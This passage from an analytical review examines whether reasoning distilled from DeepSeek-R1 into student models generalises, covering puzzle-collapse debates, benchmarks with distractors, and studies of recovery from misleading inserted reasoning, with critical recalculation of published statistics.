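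V3 came closest to R1 on familiar material. With equal budgets, the two scored about the same on MATH-500, the benchmark DeepSeek had used to show the benefit of distillation. The gap was wider on AIME 2024 and wider still on AIME 2025. We would expect this pattern if V3 had learned R1's habits mainly for well-known kinds of problem. But MATH-500 is also the easiest of the three, so both models may simply have come close to the maximum score given enough attempts.

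The researchers treat V3 and R1 as one model with and without thinking, but V3 is also R1's student. The two models are the same size and had the same budget, so neither size nor budget explains the gap between them. The result compares a student with its teacher, but it doesn't test distillation because only the distilled V3 was included. An undistilled V3 might have collapsed earlier or at the same puzzle sizes.

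R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a student model trained on complete traces, followed the same pattern as the other reasoning models in the study. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and near that point it began to write less, even though it had plenty of tokens left. R1 did this too, so imitation can't be the main cause.

The size at which models fail depends heavily on the puzzle. Reasoning models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi problems that need about 100 moves, yet failed on River Crossing problems that need 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so were rare in the models' training data. If so, familiarity with a puzzle matters even for R1, which learned mainly through RL.

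### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics objected that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. Lawsen (2025) makes this case in the most detail in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

The clearest mistake is in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The models got zero on these unsolvable versions. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from their revised paper. The objection is right but changes little, because the models already failed at three pairs.

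Lawsen also argues that long solutions run into output limits. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the list of moves for N disks takes roughly

$$10\,(2^N-1)$$

tokens. That is about 41,000 for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the models could write at most 64,000. Twelve disks is therefore the most that R1 could have solved. But R1 was already at zero with nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,100 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models decide to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures. It doesn't explain the illegal moves that the simulator found early in many solutions, because a list that stops early can still be correct as far as it goes.

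A third objection is that small errors add up, as they do in a Verbose ListOps story, because one wrong move spoils the whole solution. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which take 255 moves. If errors are independent, that corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate, it would solve nine disks 3.3% of the time, and the chance of all 25 attempts failing would be about 43%. R1's drop from 18.2% to zero could therefore happen without a sudden breakdown in its reasoning.

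Shojaee and colleagues reply that errors come too early for accumulated slips to explain, typically around move 40 or 50 with eight disks. A steady error rate would put many errors near the start, but at R1's rate, the average failed attempt should go wrong at around move 90. If R1's failures resemble those of the other models, some attempts must go wrong from the beginning, so accumulated slips are probably only part of the explanation.

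Their other reply is weaker. They ran R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, and it failed with eight disks, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with random sampling. They conclude that random sampling doesn't cause the collapse. But there is only one starting position for eight disks, so at temperature zero R1 gives essentially the same answer every time. A model that succeeds 18.2% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, so this failure is very little evidence about the role of sampling.

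The researchers also gave the models an algorithm for two of the puzzles, but this didn't help. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm gives the moves directly, and the models very likely knew it already. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries every legal move and backtracks when stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search. The Tower of Hanoi result is good evidence that these models struggle to carry out a long procedure, while the Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence of this.

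When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials and didn't include V3 or R1. The program is a textbook exercise, so success may show only that the models remember it. Asking for the program is the better way to get the puzzle solved. The two experiments test different things, but because the puzzle is so famous, neither shows much about whether a model can handle an unfamiliar structure.

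### Puzzles with no published solutions

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PUZZLEPLEX*, tried to avoid famous puzzles. They used 15 puzzles that they either took from a computing magazine's column or wrote themselves, and chose ones with no publicly available strategy. In the puzzles without chance, models played one move at a time, alone in some puzzles and against another model in others. In a separate test, the models wrote programs to play all 15.

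| Model | Playing move by move | Programs, average | Programs, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Hand-written strategies | 0.70 | 0.73 | – |

V3 scored about the same as GPT-4.1 when playing move by move and worse when writing programs. On Pan and Williams's bare expressions, V3 had led GPT-4.1 by 55 points. V3's advantage on nested arithmetic therefore doesn't extend to every problem with formal rules. This fits the view that distilled reasoning stays brittle, although the two models differ in far more than distillation.

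These scores are rough. The 95% intervals for the move-by-move totals are ±0.10 for V3 and ±0.11 for GPT-4.1, and each model played only ten versions of every single-player puzzle at each difficulty. Scores in the two-player games also depend on the opponents. R1's lead over V3 is fairly convincing in the two-player games, where R1 won 66% of the points at both difficulties and V3 won about 51%. Long and colleagues didn't match the models' token use, so much of that lead may come from the length of R1's reasoning.

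### The same easy problem with different numbers

A model can also fail when a problem's structure stays the same. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a problem that a child can solve. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the task is to find how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also his sister.

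The researchers changed only the numbers and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never. Chance can't explain this gap, since the standard error for 30 trials is at most about 9 percentage points. Chat models that failed the problem did well on control questions that differed only in their ending, such as how many girls there are in total, so they could read the problem and add one.

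For reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues used newer problems that were less likely to have leaked into training data. One of them replaces siblings with male and female friends. The table shows average scores over six versions of that problem, next to scores on AIME 2024:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
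| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

All of these models except R1 are students trained by SFT on reasoning traces. OpenThoughts3-7B solved more competition problems than s1.1-32B but only a tenth as many friends problems. High scores in competition mathematics don't guarantee that a student can answer a simple question with a small trap in it.

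Distillation still seems to have helped the larger students. Most reasoning models with about 32 billion weights averaged between 30% and 60% over this problem and two harder ones. Two chat models more than ten times as large, DeepSeek-V3 and the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, averaged well below 20%. Size therefore can't explain the reasoning models' advantage, but the long traces they write could. The main comparison also leaves out the students' own starting models, so it doesn't directly measure what distillation added to any one of them.

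The two 32-billion-weight students in the table show how much the details of training can matter. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 8 points higher than s1.1-32B on AIME but only 0.3% on the friends problem. A model that avoided the trap even some of the time would score higher, which suggests that it misreads the problem in the same way nearly every time or gives its answers in a form that the scoring program rejects. Tallying its wrong answers would show which. If almost all of them were one too low, the student would be leaving out Alice's counterpart in the story.

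An average score also doesn't show how much a model's results vary between versions. A model that always solves three of the six versions and never solves the others averages 50%, and so does one that solves each version half the time. Nezhurina and colleagues found that most of the reasoning models scored very differently on different versions. These differences were about as large in R1 and QwQ-32B, which were also trained with RL, as in students trained by SFT alone, so RL doesn't seem to prevent them.

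They also showed that narrow training can make a model look more skilled than it is. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on examples of the original Alice problem mixed with general instruction data, and its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still failed on a closely related version that mentions both Alice and Bob. However, the Alice examples all came from one template, whereas a normal distillation set contains thousands of different reasoning problems.

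The study's test problems come from only a few templates, as its researchers acknowledge. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

### Training a student to answer without the trace

None of these studies separates what distillation changes in a student's weights from what the student gains by writing more. *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, ICML 2026) varies the amount of writing directly. The teacher is a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion weights, and the student is a Qwen2.5 chat model with half a billion. The student learns either school arithmetic or Countdown, the number game that Ren and colleagues used as training data.

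Kalwar and colleagues distill the same teacher into the same student model in several ways and compare how the resulting students perform on out-of-distribution problems. Because the models stay the same, differences between the students can't come from model size. Some students learn from the teacher's full trace and solution, while others learn to produce the solution after seeing only 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens sampled from the trace. The researchers also compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's text with on-policy distillation.

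Countdown makes this a hard test. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, joined by any of four operations in each of three places and bracketed in five ways:

$$24\times4^3\times5=7{,}680$$

Many of these expressions are equivalent, but far too many remain for a small model to try one by one before it writes its first token. A student that answers immediately needs a shortcut, such as recognising that 73 is close to 77, which is 7 × 11. If its shortcuts also worked on larger or differently built puzzles, that would be strong evidence that distillation had put a general method into its weights. If it did well on familiar puzzles but failed on changed ones, while the student that writes out its reasoning succeeded on both, the ability to adapt would depend on the written reasoning.

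The abstract gives no scores, so we can't tell which of these happens. Silvestri and Cetin's model, which learned to answer from truncated reasoning, barely improved on Countdown, so the task is probably difficult. But their model was trained only on school word problems, while Kalwar and colleagues' student is trained on Countdown itself.

The answer matters most for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a long trace. A half-billion-parameter student is a poor stand-in for a model more than a thousand times its size, but the same design would work with a larger student. Comparing that student with its starting model at each trace length would show how much of its skill on changed problems remains when it has to answer briefly.

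## Tests with irrelevant text and misleading steps

The puzzle tests change a problem's structure but, unlike the story about Maria's eggs, contain very little irrelevant text. If distilled reasoning is brittle, adding irrelevant text should reduce students' accuracy more than that of comparable models.

A model can get Maria's problem wrong in three ways. It can miss a relevant fact, such as that each box holds 6 eggs. It can lose track of an intermediate result, such as the 4 eggs left over after filling 6 boxes. Or it can work on something irrelevant, such as how to pack the 15 jars of honey, and never return to the eggs.

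These three failures need different remedies, but a final score doesn't separate them, and Verbose ListOps mixes them all. False leads matter most to the dispute about distillation because R1's traces are supposed to teach a model to notice a wrong step and go back.

### Finding one fact among many documents

Wang, Li and Zeng (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Capabilities*, compared four R1-Distill students with the models DeepSeek made them from. The researchers placed the one document that answered each factual question among 9 to 79 others on similar topics, and averaged the scores over ten positions for that document.

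| Starting model | Its accuracy, 10 and 80 documents | Student's accuracy, 10 and 80 documents | Student's drop minus starting model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9%, 47.1% | 62.9%, 49.3% | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.1%, 48.2% | 70.5%, 61.4% | −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.6%, 55.5% | 73.4%, 65.0% | −9.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.4%, 71.5% | 83.4%, 76.3% | −4.8 |

The last column is the student's drop minus its starting model's drop, a difference that can't be calculated for V3 on Verbose ListOps. It is negative for three of the four students, so extra documents hurt them less than they hurt their starting models. The students' accuracy also depended less on where the key document was.

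For three of the four pairs, every score without documents is a multiple of 1/199, so the test probably had 199 questions. The standard error of the difference between two models would then be at most about 5 points. The 14-billion-weight student's 13.3-point lead with 80 documents is convincing, but the 8-billion-weight student's 2.2-point lead could easily be chance.

Remembering more facts doesn't explain why the students did better. Without any documents, three of the four answered fewer questions correctly than their starting models, and the fourth did about the same. But the students could write up to 4,096 tokens, and in the published examples they go through the documents one by one, comparing names and dates with the question.

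Asking the starting models to reason before answering didn't produce the same benefit. With 80 documents, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by about 3 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 16. The comparison is a little unfair because three of the starting models had no chat training and the scoring required an exact match. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had chat training, also lost about 2 points by reasoning first, while its distilled version gained about 5.

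This is good evidence that distillation doesn't make models worse at ignoring irrelevant text. But the test can only detect a missed fact or an answer taken from the wrong document, and it involves no intermediate results that a model could lose.

### Reasoning through a long document

*DocPuzzle* (Zhuang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) requires much more reasoning. It has 100 questions in Chinese about documents averaging roughly 10,000 tokens, such as financial reports, policies and scientific papers. Each question involves at least two kinds of reasoning, and one takes nine steps through figures on the semiconductor market. A language model grades each response against the correct answer and a checklist of required points, so a lucky guess usually gets no credit.

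| Model | Normal prompt | Prompt to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7% | 46.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32.7% | 36.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives the distilled student 41.3%, but the results table lists that score for a different model, QwQ-32B-Preview.)

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned by SFT on another model's traces generalises poorly to complex reasoning over long documents. Their student model comes close to R1 on mathematics and code but scores 27 points lower than R1 on long-document reasoning.

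A rough calculation supports part of this. Distillation evidently helped far more with competition mathematics than with these documents. The student closed about a fifth of the gap between the Qwen chat model and R1 on the documents. Scores from earlier studies suggest that it closed almost nine tenths of the gap between the Qwen base model and R1 on AIME 2024.

But the student scored 7 points higher than its chat-trained sibling, or 3.4 points higher when the sibling was given a step-by-step prompt. With 100 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points, so distillation might have helped considerably or not at all. The researchers also sampled the student's answers with very little randomness, which may have lowered its score. Wang and colleagues used a higher temperature to reduce repetition.

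R1 is also about twenty times as large as this student. Size can't fully explain R1's lead, because V3 is equally large and trails R1 by at least 20 points. Marjanović and colleagues also found that R1 did much better than V3 on 671 questions that draw on several long documents, although Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model, beat both.

A model could get a *DocPuzzle* question wrong because it missed a fact, lost track of a result or followed a false lead. The benchmark's checklists include some of the intermediate values, so counting which ones each model got wrong would help distinguish these causes.

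Arithmetic problems allow tighter control over the irrelevant text. In GSM-Infinite, Zhou and colleagues add noise in the form of quantities that depend on the real ones but don't affect the answer. In Maria's story, this could be a sentence saying that her neighbour has twice as many eggs. The score adds up a model's accuracy as the number of operations increases, so a higher score means the model can handle longer calculations.

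| Model | No noise | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 314 |
| Mistral-Large | 2,508 | 914 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2,187 | 927 | 564 |

V3 falls from well ahead of the Qwen model to well behind it, much as it did against GPT-4.1 on Verbose ListOps. At 32,000 tokens it keeps 9% of its noise-free score, compared with Qwen's 26%. However, Mistral-Large keeps only 13% and ends level with V3. This version of Mistral-Large came out before R1, so a chat model's score can drop this much even if the model learned nothing from R1.

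The researchers left reasoning models out of the noisy tests because of the cost. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a distilled student with the same model before distillation on word problems with added irrelevant sentences.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) already provides a scoring method for such a test. It adds 1 to 15 irrelevant statements to a word problem and separately scores the individual steps, the path through the problem and the final answer. If a model takes the right path but carries a wrong value forward, it has probably lost or miscalculated an intermediate result. If its path includes an irrelevant quantity, the added text has misled it.

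On problems with five steps, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. Errors increased faster with added irrelevant statements when problems had more steps, so a student model that copes with irrelevant text on easy problems may still fail on longer ones.

### Text that resembles the question

A random document mostly makes facts harder to find, while a text that resembles the question can also mislead the model. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models with both kinds of text on 11 benchmarks covering multi-document questions, mathematics, science, social bias and tool use. To each problem they added a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that a language model had written to look relevant without helping.

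Passages that looked relevant usually lowered scores the most, cutting the models' averages by between 30% and 81%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the 81% drop. It was the only one of the seven models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, though Qwen also used distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models. A newer version of R1 lost only 34%, which makes the student look far more fragile than its teacher.

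Much of that contrast comes from the kind of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the n benchmark scores:

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1/x_i}$$

A single score near zero makes the sum very large and drags H down. The student's score on a simulated customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that one score accounts for 72% of the sum. The ordinary mean, calculated from the same published scores, gives a different picture:

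| Model | Drop in harmonic mean | Drop in ordinary mean | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.6% | 44.7% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.9% | 35.8% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 40.5% | 36.3% | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 28.9% | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 34.2% | 24.7% | 18.7 |

The student still lost the largest share of its score, but it lost fewer points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score fell much more on questions that combine facts from several documents. On one such benchmark, MuSiQue, it fell from 60.0% to 8.1%, while R1's fell from 80.0% to 67.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost more than half its score there. The researchers didn't test Llama-3.1-8B, the student's starting model, so the results don't show how much distillation contributed.

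The results suggest that false leads cause much of the trouble. The more closely the added text resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became, but making the added text longer didn't lead to longer answers.

R1 has a related weakness that its students could copy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that on problems with irrelevant details, R1 often became less accurate as it reasoned for longer, because it fixated on those details. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) reports that a remark about how much cats sleep, added to a mathematics problem, more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers found such sentences by attacking V3, and many of them also caused errors in R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

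### Training a student to ignore distractions

Lee and colleagues also tried to make models more robust. They built a training set of problems with distractors and used it for SFT and for RL. In one version of RL, the model was rewarded only for its final answer. In another, called RARE, it could also earn a reward for picking out the helpful information while it reasoned. These are the ordinary means for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, again calculated from the published scores:

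| Added text | No remedy | Prompting | SFT | RL | RL with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 36.2 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| Random chat | 37.2 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
| Text resembling the question | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |

RL with RARE did best in every row. RL that rewarded only the answer helped a lot in two rows but slightly hurt in the third. SFT also helped a lot in those two rows but hurt much more in the third, so the researchers' conclusion that SFT fails is too sweeping for this student. That conclusion fits the two Qwen3 models better, since SFT lowered their harmonic means by 29% to 41%.

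RARE's most impressive published result needs a correction. The paper reports a harmonic mean of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, 55% higher than with no remedy. But a harmonic mean can't exceed the ordinary mean, which is 51.0 for the same 11 scores. The correct harmonic mean is about 45, a gain of 25%.

The weak results for prompting may depend on the prompt. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) found that telling older models they could ignore irrelevant information improved their accuracy on school mathematics. Lee and colleagues used a more elaborate technique for searching large collections of documents, so the simple instruction could still be worth trying.

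### False leads inside the model's own reasoning

Researchers can isolate the effect of a false lead by placing it directly in a model's reasoning. The question stays short and clear, so the model has no trouble finding the facts. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

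When asked, a student could usually recognize that a piece of reasoning addressed the wrong question. But when the same sort of text was inserted into its own trace, it tended to carry on with the wrong question. Larger students were more vulnerable to short insertions than smaller ones.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the insertion helped considerably when the inserted reasoning contained a mistake, but only a little when it was irrelevant. A student can therefore recognise an irrelevant passage and write "wait" without returning to its task. The size pattern also appeared in EXAONE Deep, a model family trained with RL, so SFT isn't the only possible cause.

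Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They cut off a model's trace partway through a question it could solve, then added "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the model's trace for another question. In the egg problem, the trace might divide 40 by 6 and then switch to calculating how many vans 60 people need. The recovery rate is the share of trials in which the model still answers the original question correctly.

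The misleading text came from the same model, which ensures that it sounds natural. Text from other models gave similar results. These are some of the scores on 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models normally solve every time:

| Model | Average on mathematics benchmarks | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
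| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

AM-Thinking-32B has the best benchmark average of the 15 models and the second-worst recovery rate. Li and Goyal write that stronger models are often more fragile, but the overall relationship is weak. The rank correlation between benchmark score and recovery is about −0.2 for mathematics and −0.4 for code, and with so few models either could be due to chance.

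Students are not always more fragile than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from QwQ-32B, and Qwen3-1.7B learned from larger Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-32B. Both students recover more often than those teachers.

Insertions at the start of the trace did the most harm. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered from only 21.0% of these, compared with 88.5% when the insertion came four fifths of the way through. Models usually restate the question in their first paragraph, and keeping that paragraph before the insertion raised the model's recovery rate to 74.5%. Many failures therefore seem to happen because the model loses track of which question it is answering, even though the question is still in its prompt.

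### Do students inherit poor recovery?

The released models differ in too many ways to show what causes poor recovery, so Li and Goyal trained their own students from Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each size, they trained separate students on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces with correct answers. The three teachers are about equally good at mathematics, but AM-Thinking recovers less than half as often as the other two.

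All three teachers produced students with similar MATH-500 scores, but AM-Thinking's students recovered significantly less often. This was true after 300 training steps for the two smaller sizes and throughout training for the largest. Rejection sampling can't remove this kind of weakness, which Li and Goyal think lies in the teacher's style of reasoning.

AM-Thinking is the only teacher in the experiment with poor recovery, so some other peculiarity of its traces could be responsible. The students also ranked in the same order as their teachers but recovered less often. Even the better 7-billion-parameter students recovered in at most about a quarter of the trials, while QwQ-32B recovered in four fifths. These students had trained on roughly 8,000 problems, whereas OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had a recovery rate of 95.2%, had trained on 1.2 million examples.

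Small datasets made recovery unpredictable. Students trained on 600 or 800 carefully chosen examples had very different recovery rates at different points in training, even when their MATH-500 scores were almost the same. LIMO-32B, which recovered worst of the released models, was trained on 817 examples. These results are a reason to test the recovery of the student trained on 920 R1 traces before calling its reasoning flexible, even though it did very well on exams.

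After SFT had stopped helping the smaller AM-Thinking students, Li and Goyal trained them further with RL. This raised their recovery rates by 15 to 29 points, closing the gap with the other teachers' students, but raised their benchmark scores by only 5 to 8 points. RL may help because students practice on their own failed attempts, but it doesn't guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B had RL after its SFT and still recovered poorly.

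The researchers also did the opposite and gave models the beginning of a correct solution from a stronger model. On mathematics problems that ten of the models could rarely or never solve alone, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time even with this help. Models distilled from R1 did about as well with help from QwQ-32B as with help from R1, so familiarity with the teacher's style helped little. On problems they could already solve, the models succeeded about 98% of the time with the same kind of help, which means that another model's text didn't by itself make them fail.

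### What a trace adds when the evidence contains distractors

Unlike these experiments, *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a student on long-document reasoning and then moves it to a new set of documents. In its method, REDIST, the student (Qwen3-8B) first writes its own attempts at questions from MuSiQue. A teacher model then uses the supplied documents to revise correct attempts and repair wrong ones. REDIST gives each version to an untrained copy of the student and keeps the one that leads that copy to assign the highest probability to the correct answer.

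The researchers trained students on MuSiQue alone and tested them there and on two other benchmarks with questions about several documents, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and HotpotQA. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference:

| Training material | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
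| Teacher's traces, written without the student's attempt | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Student models trained on answers alone did much better on MuSiQue than those trained on their own traces, but worse on 2Wiki. Li and colleagues found this reversal in all four models they tested, although the 2Wiki difference for Qwen3-4B was only half a point. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because a student's own correct traces cover only questions it could already answer.

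A stricter comparison used identical REDIST traces and changed only which tokens counted towards the loss. When all tokens counted equally, the student scored 59.2 on MuSiQue, the familiar benchmark, and 65.2 on 2Wiki, the new one. When only the answer tokens counted, it scored 57.3 on MuSiQue and 41.7 on 2Wiki. Learning to write the reasoning therefore added only 1.9 points on MuSiQue but 23.5 on 2Wiki.

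The teacher's traces helped with 2Wiki only when the teacher started from the student's attempt. This fits other evidence that students learn best from text similar to their own. It also means that a student can score well on the training benchmark but transfer poorly, even when every trace contains sensible reasoning. The transfer is fairly narrow, since all three benchmarks use similar questions. On QuALITY, a test of understanding long documents, REDIST raised accuracy only from 62.3% to 64.0%.

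These scores don't show whether a student missed a fact, lost a connection between facts, or followed a false lead, but one published answer is a clear example of a false lead. On a 2Wiki question about the nationalities of two film directors, a student trained with a rival method found the right directors but added a third person from a document about a different film. It treated that person's nationality as relevant and got the answer wrong.
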